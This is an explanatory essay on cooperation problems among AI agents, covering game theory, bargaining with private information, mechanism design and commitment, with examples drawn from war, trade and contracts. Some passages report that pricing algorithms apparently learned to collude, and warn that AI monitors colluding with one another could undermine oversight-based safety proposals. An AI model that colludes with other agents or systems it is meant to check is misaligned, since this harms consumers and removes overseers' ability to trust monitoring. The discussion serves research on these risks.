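# Cooperation problems in AI design: private information, commitment and combining preferences

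## What a cooperation problem is, and three reasons cooperation fails

A cooperation problem is a situation in which some outcome is better for everyone involved than the one their separate choices produce. Economists and political scientists have studied such problems among people, firms and states for decades, largely with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The same problems arise among AI agents, which are software systems that make offers, place orders or run other programs to pursue a goal someone has set. Most of today's agents are large language models with access to tools.

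Suppose two manufacturers need the same component, and each buys it through an AI purchasing agent. The supplier offers a discount on large orders, but neither manufacturer needs enough parts to qualify alone. If each agent pays half the deposit on a joint order, both firms save money. If only one agent pays, its firm must take the whole order and ends up with parts it cannot use. The other firm can then buy those parts from it below cost. So neither agent pays the deposit, and both firms buy at the list price even though a joint order would have saved them both money.

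Each manufacturer is a principal, the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. A game consists of the players, the strategies open to each, and each player's payoff under every combination of strategies. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own alone. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. The joint order would be a Pareto improvement on the two separate orders, but only the separate orders are an equilibrium.

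Cooperation is impossible only when interests conflict completely, so that every gain to one side is a loss to the other. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that such games are rare. If games are distinguished only by how the players rank the outcomes, there are 144 distinct games for two players with two options each, and the vast majority contain some common interest.

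### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The purchasing agents are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a cooperation problem. "Cooperate" means paying half the deposit, and "defect" means withholding it. The payoffs below come from *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, lecture slides by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. Each cell shows A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
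|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A gets more by defecting in both cases, and the same holds for B. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 2 each if both had cooperated.

Better information does not help, because both players already know every payoff, and A would defect even if it knew what B was about to do. Talking does not help either. If A promises to cooperate and B believes it, B's best reply is to defect and collect 3.

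In other games, better information can solve the problem. Dafoe and colleagues describe two researchers who each choose between problem C and problem D. The first prefers C whatever the second does. The second gets 1 from either problem if they both work on it, −0.1 if she works on C alone, and 0 if she works on D alone. If she doesn't know his preference and thinks he is equally likely to choose either problem, she expects 0.45 from C and 0.5 from D. She therefore picks D, and both do worse than if they had both chosen C. If she learns that he prefers C, she picks C too, and both get 1.

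Cooperation fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the players can't make binding conditional promises. Suppose A could bind itself to cooperate if and only if B cooperates. B would then get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it would cooperate. An unconditional promise would fail even if it were binding, because B could defect and get 3.

### Three obstacles

One reason cooperation fails is private information, meaning facts relevant to a deal that only one party knows. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, give the example of a used car sale. The seller knows the car's condition, but the buyer doesn't and can't take the seller's word for it, so a good car may go unsold even though both would have gained from the sale. AI agents that negotiate a price for two firms face the same difficulty. Neither knows what the deal is worth to the other side,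 so each must weigh a more favourable demand against the risk that the other refuses. Sometimes their demands are incompatible and the talks fail, even though some price would have suited both firms. Hammond and colleagues argue that general progress in AI may not fix this, because the failure stems from incentives and not from a lack of skill. That seems right, because a better negotiator may guess the other side's limit more accurately but may also hide its own more effectively.

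A commitment problem arises when a party would later gain by breaking its promise and cannot bind itself to keep it. Conitzer gives the example of a driver who is waiting for a parking space and blocking the car behind. If she stays put, she gets 3 and the driver behind gets 0. If she moves aside and he drives past, she gets 4 and he gets 1. But once she has moved, he can steal the space, which gives him 3 and her 0. She knows he would steal it, so she stays put, although both would be better off if he could bind himself to drive on. Software agents may find it especially hard to win this kind of trust because, as Hammond and colleagues note, a deployer can run them remotely and create or destroy them easily. A firm whose agent promises delivery next month could delete that agent next week and open talks under another name.

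The third reason cooperation fails is that people may have no agreed way to combine their preferences. Suppose three siblings inherit a house, and one wants to live in it, one to let it and one to sell it. Even if they know one another's wishes perfectly and can sign any contract they like, they can still lack an agreed way to decide. AI developers face the same problem when they train a language model on human feedback. Conitzer (2024) points out in *Game Theory and Social Choice for Cooperative AI* that someone must choose which people give the feedback, and then how to aggregate it when they disagree. Arrow's theorem, a central result on voting, shows that no procedure can meet a short list of reasonable conditions without making one voter a dictator. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) considers two states, companies or individuals who might build or buy one AI system to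 serve them both. If they cannot agree on what it should do, they may each obtain a separate system, and the two systems will then compete.

### Where the framing comes from

Dafoe and colleagues, most of them then at the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed "Cooperative AI" as a field of research. They sorted the capabilities that cooperation needs into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, meaning the norms, rules and authorities that structure behaviour. They illustrated each with a small game. The researchers who choose between C and D lack understanding. The Stag Hunt illustrates communication. Two hunters get 1 each if both hunt the stag and nothing if both hunt hares, while a lone stag hunter loses 1.2. Both joint choices are equilibria, and a hunter who announces "stag" settles which one they reach, provided the other understands him. Chicken illustrates commitment.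 Two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Talking achieves little because each has a reason to pretend not to hear, but if one driver can visibly bind himself to go straight, the other's best reply is to swerve. Institutions can make cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance by making the same two parties meet repeatedly, so that each can respond to a defection later.

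The focus on information and commitment comes from political science. Dafoe and colleagues drew on James Fearon and Robert Powell, who studied why states fight wars when a settlement would leave both sides better off. On this account, rational parties fail to cooperate only if they face an information problem or a commitment problem. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) applied the argument to advanced AI systems.

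Fearon also listed stakes that the parties cannot divide, but Clifton sets this reason aside using an argument from Powell. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each. One of them would win a war with probability *p*, and war reduces each side's payoff by *c*. Fighting then has an expected payoff of *pd* − *c* for that country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* for the other. If both trust a simulator that estimates *p*, they can hold a lottery with the same odds instead. Their expected payoffs are then *pd* and (1 − *p*)*d*, each higher by *c* than from fighting. The argument works only if the loser of the lottery hands over the territory, so the problem of indivisible stakes becomes a commitment problem.

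The idea that preferences are hard to combine has a separate origin in social choice theory, which Dafoe and colleagues discuss under institutions. Fearon's and Powell's reasoning gives some grounds to doubt that this difficulty can prevent a deal between two parties. If both are well informed and can commit to an agreement, they should prefer many ways of sharing a gain to losing it. This doubt is weaker when one system must serve thousands of people, because somebody has to choose the rule that decides for all of them, and different rules favour different people.

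In *Two Kinds of Cooperative AI Challenges*, a talk at a 2020 workshop on cooperative AI, Fearon distinguished playing games from designing them. Players have to reach a good outcome among those the game allows, as the stag hunters do. A designer changes the rules or the payoffs so that the players' own choices lead to a better outcome. A Prisoner's Dilemma played only once has a single equilibrium, so the outcome can be improved only by changing the game, not by playing it more skilfully. Fearon found it fairly clear how AI might help with play, but less clear how it might help with design. Dafoe and colleagues report his conjecture that design is the harder and more important problem.

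### Why aligned agents can still fail

Much AI safety research concerns the relation between an agent and its own principal. Dafoe and colleagues call this the "vertical" coordination problem and the one between two or more principals the "horizontal" problem. Even a complete solution to the vertical problem would leave the horizontal one unsolved.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) makes the distinction precise. In a delegation game, the same actions determine two sets of payoffs, one for the agents, who act, and one for the principals, who live with the results. An agent is perfectly aligned if it has the same preferences as its principal, and perfectly capable if it always chooses the best available response to what the other agents do.

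In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car alone on its road gets 6 from the motorway or 2 from the beachfront. If both cars take the same road, congestion reduces these payoffs to 3 and 0. Suppose each car pursues exactly what its passenger wants. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, getting 3 rather than 2 if the other car is on the motorway and 6 rather than 0 if it is on the beachfront. So both cars take the motorway, and each passenger gets 3. If a coin toss had decided which car got the motorway, each passenger would have got 4 on average.

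The loss can be much greater. Sourbut and colleagues show that even with perfect control of every agent, a game's only equilibrium can leave the principals arbitrarily far short of what was achievable. For example, suppose a Prisoner's Dilemma has more extreme payoffs, where a lone defector gets 1, a lone cooperator 0, two cooperators 0.99 each and two defectors 0.01 each. Both agents serve their principals faithfully and defect, for the same reasons as before, so each principal gets 0.01 when 0.99 was possible.

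One might try to avoid this problem by aligning every agent with the common good instead of with its own principal. Agents with identical goals would have no conflict of interest, though they might still fail to coordinate. But another of Conitzer's games shows that nearly identical goals are not enough. Two agents each supply part of a service and choose that part's quality, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. The overall quality is the lower of the two numbers. Both agents care mainly about overall quality, but each also gains slightly from being the lower one. If both choose 100, each gets 111. An agent that drops to 90 gets 112 and leaves the other with 90. The other's best reply is to drop to 80, and undercutting remains the best reply until both agents reach 0, where each gets 11. In his 2024 talk, Conitzer added that any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that considers only the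 agent's own payoff will lead to this outcome if both agents use it. It is less certain that all real agents would go that low. Conitzer's slides raise the possibility that people's cognitive limits protect them from some such spirals, and that designers might reproduce those limits in machines.

Hammond and colleagues place such conflicts in a broader taxonomy of three ways a group of agents can fail. Miscoordination occurs among agents that share a goal. Conflict occurs among agents whose goals partly differ, and the term covers every outcome that leaves a Pareto improvement unused, from a lawsuit to an exhausted fishery. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, such as price-fixing. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about one another, whereas conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become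 more capable.

The taxonomy also lists seven risk factors behind these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that a group has but its members lack), and weaknesses in multi-agent security. Combining preferences is not on the list. Hammond and colleagues say that the main approaches in social choice theory assume a central decision-maker, which independent agents do not have.

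Collusion also matters for the vertical problem, because some safety proposals have AI systems monitor one another and rely on them not to cooperate. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, applies the economics of information, mechanisms and commitment to the vertical problem, with a human as the principal and a possibly misaligned model as the agent.

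### What each kind of evidence can show

Evidence on cooperation among AI agents comes from proofs, experiments and the record of deployed systems. A proof shows what follows from its assumptions for every agent that satisfies them, including agents nobody has built yet, but it cannot show that a particular agent satisfies them. Clifton warns that systems with a human in the loop, or opaque systems produced by evolutionary training, may follow a complicated mix of rules of thumb that is hard to capture with a utility function.

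In an experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Because the training was the main difference, the result supports the claim that incompatible conventions cause failures. The experiment does not measure how often real cars would fail, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old.

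Deployed systems handle real money and deal with real counterparties, conditions that no laboratory game fully reproduces, but investigators can seldom isolate the cause of what they observe. Profit margins rose at German petrol stations after many of them adopted adaptive pricing algorithms. Hammond and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the algorithms learned to collude, though the researchers who studied the stations had to infer the collusion from prices. Failed deals are even harder to study from outside, because an observer who doesn't know the costs and instructions each side kept private cannot tell whether both principals would have gained from the deal.

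## What theory proves about private information

### Why rational parties still fight

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) traced some wars to private information combined with a reason to misrepresent it. Private information alone would not explain much, because two sides that would both gain from a settlement could tell each other what they need to know to find it.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1 to each of them. Each would win a fight with probability 1/2, and fighting costs A 0.1, so a fight is worth 0.4 to A. B knows its own cost of fighting, but A knows only that it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. A fight is therefore worth 0.4 to a low-cost ("tough") B and 0.1 to a high-cost ("weak") B. A makes a single, final offer of a share of the prize, and B either accepts it or fights.

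If A offers 0.4, both types of B accept and A keeps 0.6. If A offers 0.1, a weak B accepts and leaves A 0.9, while a tough B fights and leaves A 0.4. The two types are equally likely, so the low offer gives A 0.65 on average. A therefore offers 0.1, and half the time the result is a fight. The fight wastes 0.2 in total, and both sides would have preferred any split that gave B between 0.4 and 0.6. A has still made no mistake, because the low offer gives it more on average as long as the chance of facing a tough B is below 60%.

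A tough B could try telling A that it is tough. But if A believed such claims and raised its offer to 0.4, a weak B would make the same claim and get 0.4 instead of 0.1, so A learns nothing from the claim. Fearon proves more generally that if announcements have no direct effect on payoffs and A does not pick its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had stayed silent.

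He finds the pattern in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The same logic applies to lawsuits and price negotiations, where the equivalent of war is a trial or a lost deal.

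### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call messages cheap talk when sending them doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff, they bind nobody and they cannot be checked. Cheap talk is useless in the example because both types of B want A to make the largest possible offer. It can convey information when the two sides' interests partly coincide. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.

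For example, a contractor's agent knows what budget a job needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The client's agent wants to set exactly that budget. The contractor wants 0.1 more, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the budget it wants. The client can't believe an exact report, because the contractor would add 0.1. But the contractor can credibly say "small" for jobs below 0.3 and "large" for the rest. The client then budgets the average for each group, 0.15 or 0.65. A contractor whose job needs 0.3 would like a budget of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it has no reason to prefer either word. It does better saying "small" for smaller jobs and "large" for larger ones. If the contractor wanted 0.25 more than the job needed, the client could learn nothing from any message. Sobel and Crawford show, under some further assumptions,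 that the receiver does better in the most informative equilibrium as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

A costly signal can work where cheap talk fails, if its cost deters liars. Suppose that in the earlier example, once A learns B's type, A and B settle at the midpoint of the splits both prefer to fighting. A tough B then gets 0.5 and a weak B gets 0.35. If A mistakes a tough B for a weak one, B refuses the 0.35 and fights, which is worth 0.4 to it. A tough B therefore gains 0.1 by being believed, while a weak B would gain 0.15 by passing as tough. Burning money in public cannot separate the two types, because any sum large enough to deter a weak B is more than a tough B would pay.

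Mobilising troops can separate a tough B from a weak one. Suppose mobilisation sets off a fight with probability 3/8. A weak B that mobilises expects 5/8 × 0.5 + 3/8 × 0.1 = 0.35, no more than it gets by staying quiet. A tough B expects 5/8 × 0.5 + 3/8 × 0.4, or about 0.46, which is more than the 0.4 it gets from a fight. So only a tough B mobilises, and A can believe the signal, but three in eight disputes with a tough B still end in a fight. As Fearon puts it, a rational state may run a real risk of war to show that it would fight, and signalling can even raise the overall risk.

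Messages between software agents are cheap talk by default, since an agent can send thousands of them for almost nothing. A marketplace could charge a flat fee for claims, but like burning money, this deters bluffing only if honest claimants gain more from being believed than bluffers do.

### What a designer can ask of a mechanism

In Fearon's model, one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. A designer could choose a different procedure, and mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies what any procedure could achieve. A mechanism, such as an auction or unstructured haggling, is a set of rules that turns the parties' messages or actions into an outcome and, often, payments.

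The standard test case has one seller with one indivisible object and one possible buyer. The object is worth *s* to the seller, who will accept no less, and *b* to the buyer, who will pay no more. These reservation prices are private information. If *b* is greater than *s*, a trade creates a surplus of *b* − *s*.

A mechanism is efficient if the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. It is incentive-compatible if neither party expects to gain by lying when the other tells the truth. It is individually rational if each party, knowing its own value but not the other's, expects to do at least as well by taking part as by staying away. It is budget-balanced if it needs no outside money.

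The revelation principle makes it unnecessary to study bargaining procedures one by one. For every equilibrium of every procedure, there is a mechanism with truthful reporting that produces the same outcomes. Both parties report their values in confidence, and the mechanism computes what each would have done in the original procedure and carries out the result. If a party could gain by misreporting its value, it could also have gained in the original procedure by acting as if it had a different value, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. Therefore, if no truthful mechanism can reach some goal, no bargaining procedure can reach it in equilibrium. The construction is almost practical with software agents, since a platform could hold both principals' reservation prices and run both negotiating programs itself.

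### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no mechanism for this test case can be efficient, incentive-compatible, individually rational and budget-balanced all at once. The theorem assumes that the two values are independent and that both parties are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain. It also assumes that each value can fall anywhere in some interval, that every part of that interval has some probability, and that the two intervals overlap, so neither party can be sure in advance whether a trade is worthwhile.

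The theorem applies only when the ranges of the buyer's and seller's possible values overlap. If the seller's value always lies between 0 and 0.4 and the buyer's between 0.6 and 1, a fixed price of 0.5 has all four properties. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) applies the theorem to agents that negotiate over energy improvements to buildings, but leaves out the overlap condition. If both sides already know that an improvement is worth more than it costs, the theorem does not rule out an efficient deal.

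The impossibility result also depends on the intervals having no gaps. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. Trade is worthwhile only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, and a fixed price of 2 leads them to trade in exactly that case. The impossibility returns if every value in between has some probability, however small.

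The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism (VCG) shows where the conflict comes from. Both parties report their values, and they trade if the buyer's report is higher. The buyer then pays the seller's reported value, and the seller receives the buyer's reported value. Each party's report affects whether they trade, but not the price that party pays or receives. A buyer who understates her value risks losing a trade she wants without lowering her price, and one who overstates it risks paying more than the object is worth to her. The same reasoning applies to the seller, so each party does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the other reports. Economists call such a rule strategy-proof, a stronger condition than incentive compatibility.

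But the buyer pays less than the seller receives. If the seller's value is 0.3 and the buyer's is 0.7, the buyer pays 0.3 and the seller receives 0.7. Each gains 0.4, but the trade creates only 0.4 in total, so someone else must supply the other 0.4. If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the shortfall averages 1/6 per pair of traders, which is also the average surplus available from trade.

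Changing the payments cannot eliminate the shortfall. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) explains that once a mechanism fixes who gets the object for each pair of values, incentive compatibility determines how a party's expected gain changes with its value. A party's expected gains under two efficient, incentive-compatible mechanisms can therefore differ only by a constant, such as an entry fee. The fee cannot exceed the expected gain of the party with the least to gain, or that party would not take part. With values between 0 and 1, a buyer who values the object at 0 and a seller who values it at 1 expect no gain, so the fee must be zero and the whole shortfall remains. For other overlapping intervals some fee may be possible, but the proof shows that it never covers the shortfall.

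The theorem applies to software agents as much as to people, if they play an equilibrium. Training agents to be honest would not by itself remove the conflict, because an honest agent reports the reservation price its principal gave it, and the principal can give it a false one. The conflict disappears only if the principals are truthful even when lying would benefit them.

### How much surplus a good mechanism can save

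Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed a simple mechanism that is not fully efficient. The buyer and the seller submit sealed offers. They trade if and only if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, and the price is the average of the two.

If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then in one equilibrium a seller with value *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. A buyer with a value of 0.6 therefore offers about 0.48. If she raised her offer slightly, she would make a few more trades, each worth about 0.12 to her. But she would also pay more in every trade she already makes, because the price rises by half of any increase in her offer. At 0.48 the two effects cancel out.

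A seller with a value of 0.4 asks for about 0.52, so he and this buyer fail to trade even though trading would create a surplus of 0.2. In general, a buyer and seller trade only if *b* is at least 1/4 higher than *s*, so 7 in every 16 worthwhile trades don't happen. These are the trades with the least to gain, however, so the mechanism still achieves 27/32 of the possible surplus, or about 84%. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, when values are distributed this way, no equilibrium of any voluntary and unsubsidised procedure achieves more.

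Real bargainers may do worse, because the sealed-offer game has many other equilibria. In one, the seller always asks for 1, the buyer always offers 0, and they never trade. But in the eight experiments reported in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, human subjects captured a large part of the gains, and their offers were broadly consistent with the equilibrium described above. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) found that even the strongest language-model agents left some gains unrealised, and they cite the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem as context for this result.

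The 84% also depends on failed offers being final. Ausubel and colleagues point out that the offers sometimes reveal a positive surplus of less than 1/4. The trade then fails, and both traders would like to reopen the talks. If they expected a second round, they would change their offers in the first. The designer therefore has its own commitment problem, since it must be bound to end the talks after a failed offer. A longer negotiation would not restore efficiency either. McAfee (2007) notes in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that bargaining over time can eventually complete every worthwhile trade, but the traders then lose as much from the delay as they would have lost from the failed deals.

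### Ways out for a marketplace

A marketplace can avoid most of the loss if it has many traders of the same good. Ausubel and colleagues report that in markets with *m* buyers and *m* sellers, where the price equates reported demand and supply, traders misreport their values less as *m* grows. The misreporting shrinks at least as fast as 1/*m*, and the resulting inefficiency at least as fast as 1/*m*². One trader's offer rarely sets the price in a large market, so misreporting risks losing a good trade for little gain. Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis (2015) found in numerical experiments that strategic behaviour hardly affects efficiency even in small markets, including some where traders' information is correlated.

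This option suits an agent marketplace for standard goods, such as hours of computing time. It does little for a custom software contract with only one possible buyer and one possible supplier. Adding more agents doesn't help if they all act for the same few principals, because the principals can coordinate the offers.

Another option is an outside subsidy. With values between 0 and 1, full efficiency requires a subsidy of at least 1/6 per pair of traders, which raises the total surplus by only about 0.03 compared with the sealed-offer game. The rest is a transfer to the traders, so the subsidy makes sense mainly for a funder who doesn't mind enriching them. Ghoroghi treats public subsidy for building improvements as part of the mechanism. Grassi (2026), in *Mechanism-Based Intelligence*, proposes to coordinate AI agents with VCG-type payments and accepts that the budget will not balance.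 An unbalanced budget is less of a problem when one organisation runs all the agents and the payments are only internal accounting.

Subsidised VCG payments would also encourage fraud in an open marketplace. The mechanism is strategy-proof for each trader separately, but the two can gain by colluding. If the seller reports 0 and the buyer reports 1, the buyer pays nothing and the seller receives 1, whatever the object is worth. Anyone who can register two agents could collect the subsidy by selling worthless objects to themselves.

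Compulsory participation removes the need for a subsidy. If a platform uses VCG and charges each party a fee of 1/12 per negotiation, whether or not they trade, the fees cover the average shortfall of 1/6. But sellers with values above about 0.59 and buyers with values below about 0.41 expect to lose, because they seldom trade and still pay the fee. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe an earlier mechanism by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet that is also efficient and needs no subsidy, but some participants would rather stay out of it.

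A company can require its own divisions to take part, and a government may be able to require the same of firms. A private marketplace usually cannot, but it can sign up principals for many negotiations before they know their values in each one. On average a principal then gains 1/12 (about 0.083) per negotiation, compared with about 0.070 from sealed offers. This arrangement works only if principals cannot skip the negotiations in which they expect to lose. The arrangement does not stop the fraud described above, because the fees are small compared with what someone can extract by submitting a false pair of reports.

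A designer may prefer a simpler rule, such as a fixed-price mechanism, in which the platform names a price and the parties trade only if both accept. McAfee shows that if the buyer's median value exceeds the seller's, any price between the two medians secures at least half of the possible surplus. Neither trader has a reason to lie or needs to predict how the other will behave. The platform's motives also matter, because Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a broker who controls access to the trade and maximises its own profit will restrict trade to keep its margin high. The table compares the options for values that are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

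| Mechanism | When trade occurs | Share of possible surplus | Outside money per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 1/2 | *s* below 1/2 and *b* above it | 75% | None |
| Sealed offers | *b* − *s* at least 1/4 | 84% | None |
| VCG with subsidy | *b* above *s* | 100% | 1/6 on average |
| VCG with compulsory fees | *b* above *s* | 100% | None on average |
| Profit-maximising broker | *b* − *s* at least 1/2 | 50% | None; the broker earns 1/24 on average |

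For one-off deals between strangers, a fixed price does only nine percentage points worse than the best equilibrium of the sealed-offer game. It may be safer, because it needs only a rough idea of the medians, while the sealed-offer result requires both sides to know the range of possible values and settle on the right equilibrium.

Changing who owns the object can also help. Ausubel and colleagues describe a result by Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer on partners who share an asset and want to transfer it to whichever of them values it most. With two partners and values between 0 and 1, an efficient, voluntary and unsubsidised mechanism exists as long as neither partner owns more than about 79% of the asset. A partner who could end up either buying or selling has no clear reason to overstate or understate her value. Two firms whose agents share reserved computing capacity could therefore start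 with equal shares, instead of one firm owning all of it and the other having to buy it.

Relaxing the theorem's other assumptions helps a designer less. If the two parties' values are correlated, a mechanism can make efficient trade possible by using one party's report to set a charge for the other, but the designer must know how the values are correlated. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade is also possible if the parties are sufficiently risk-averse, but a large firm that makes many small purchases through an agent has little reason to be risk-averse.

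### Verifiable disclosure

Private information can prevent more trades when it concerns the object's quality. Suppose a used car is worth *s* to its seller and 1.5*s* to any buyer, and only the seller knows *s*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. At a price *p*, only sellers whose cars are worth *p* or less to them will sell. Those cars are worth 0.75*p* to a buyer on average, so nobody will pay *p*. This holds at every price, so no car sells, even though each is worth more to a buyer than to its seller. Ausubel and colleagues show that no voluntary, unsubsidised mechanism can do better in this case.

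An inspection report could rescue the market. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the theory of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie, to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. Suppose every seller has a report that nobody can forge. The sellers with the best cars show theirs, because otherwise buyers would treat their cars as average. Buyers then expect less of the remaining cars, so the sellers with the next-best cars show their reports too. This continues until every seller except the one with the worst car has shown a report. Economists call this process unravelling, and it leaves buyers fully informed without a rule requiring disclosure.

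The argument requires sceptical buyers. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart that shows a low lifetime cost for one model. A buyer who knows that the salesman has figures for every model should ask about the others. But if some sellers have no evidence and the buyer can't tell which, a seller with a bad report can withhold it and pass for one of them. Unravelling can also stop early if reports are expensive to produce or show.

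Evidence is less useful when the other side can use it to take the whole surplus. In the original dispute between A and B, if B could prove that it was tough, A would offer 0.4 and they would not fight. But a tough B already gets 0.4 by fighting, so it gains nothing from the proof and would not accept even a small loss to provide it. Similarly, a buyer's agent that proves its principal will pay at most 0.6 invites a demand for exactly 0.6. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its leaders understood both armies much better than the Russians did. Fearon argues that they could not simply announce how good their forces were, because the Russians had no reason to believe them. Some information also loses its value once the other side has it. Fearon notes that states rarely publish war plans, since an enemy who knows the plans may do better in the war.

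An agent marketplace can verify facts about goods and traders, such as test results, delivery records or account balances, so disclosure is a practical remedy for hidden quality. Reservation prices are much harder to verify. A platform could certify that an agent's instructions set a limit of 0.6, but the principal may be willing to pay 0.8 and have set the lower limit to get a better price. Even someone who can prove a fact may withhold it for fear of how the other side will use it, unless the agents' programs can make disclosure conditional on that use.

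## What theory proves about commitment

### Shifting power

Two sides can know everything about each other and still fight if one of them is about to become stronger. Fearon modelled this with two states that bargain over infinitely many periods, but two periods are enough to show the logic.

Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and either side can start a war in either period. A war reduces each side's total payoff by 0.1, and the winner keeps the whole prize from then on. A would win with probability 0.2 in the first period and 0.8 in the second, and both sides know this.

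If B fights at once, it expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5, and A expects 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3. The war wastes 0.2, so both could do better with a deal. For example, B could take the whole prize in the first period and 0.6 of it in the second, which would give B 1.6 in total and A 0.4. But in the second period, A can get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting and only 0.4 by keeping the deal, so A would break it. No peace that gives A less than 0.7 in the second period will last. B can therefore count on at most 1 in the first period and 0.3 in the second, for a total of 1.3. This is less than the 1.5 it expects from fighting at once, so B attacks.

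In Fearon's account, a declining state, B, attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival, A, has grown stronger, not because it expects A to attack later. B knows exactly what A wants, and knows that A would also like to avoid the losses of a war. Fearon finds this kind of reasoning among German leaders in 1914, who feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held a stronger Russia to that promise. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk one.

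*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general condition for such breakdowns. Bargaining fails when the amount the rising side can secure by fighting grows, from one period to the next, by more than the surplus that peace would save. In the example, A's amount grows by 0.4, from 0.3 to 0.7, while peace saves only 0.2. If A's chance of winning rose only to 0.6, B could get 1.5 from peace and would have no reason to attack. A slow shift is less dangerous than a fast one, because the rising side can compensate its rival for each period's change out of that period's prize. Powell finds the same condition in models of coups, civil wars and domestic politics. For instance, a party that expects to lose power may protect its policies with inefficient bureaucratic rules so that its successors cannot undo them.

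A first-strike advantage can have the same effect. Suppose that in a single dispute over a prize worth 1, the side that attacks first wins with probability 0.7, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Attacking first is then worth 0.6, so each side would do better to attack unless a peaceful split gives it at least 0.6. No split of 1 can give both sides that much.

A concession can itself shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon suggests that the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more, and that his inability to credibly promise not to may have contributed to a war both sides wished to avoid. A firm has a similar worry about sharing its customer data as part of a deal if the data would let the other side approach those customers directly.

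The rising side can sometimes avoid being attacked by giving up part of its future strength. If A could hold its chance of winning at 0.6, B would not need to attack, and A would get 0.5 instead of the 0.3 it expects from war. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was supposed to let its rivals make matching gains, which reduced their reason to attack it.

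### The same problem in contracts and government

A milder version of the problem, known as hold-up, arises in business. Suppose a supplier could spend 4 on adapting its software for one client. The adapted software would be worth 6 to that client and nothing to anyone else. The client promises to pay 5, which would leave each side with a gain of 1. But once the supplier has spent the money, the client can renegotiate the price. If they then split the 6 equally, the supplier receives 3 and loses 1. A supplier that foresees this does not adapt the software, and neither side gains. A contract that fixes the price in advance solves the problem only if whoever enforces it, such as a court, can check that the software is what the supplier promised.

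In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Kydland and Prescott showed that even a government that wants only what is best for its citizens can face a commitment problem. One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. The government wants people to believe that it won't protect houses there, but if people build anyway, its best policy is to put up dams. People foresee this and build. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is best in advance but stops being best once other people have acted. Kydland and Prescott concluded that a government can do better by following a fixed rule than by choosing the best policy again at each moment.

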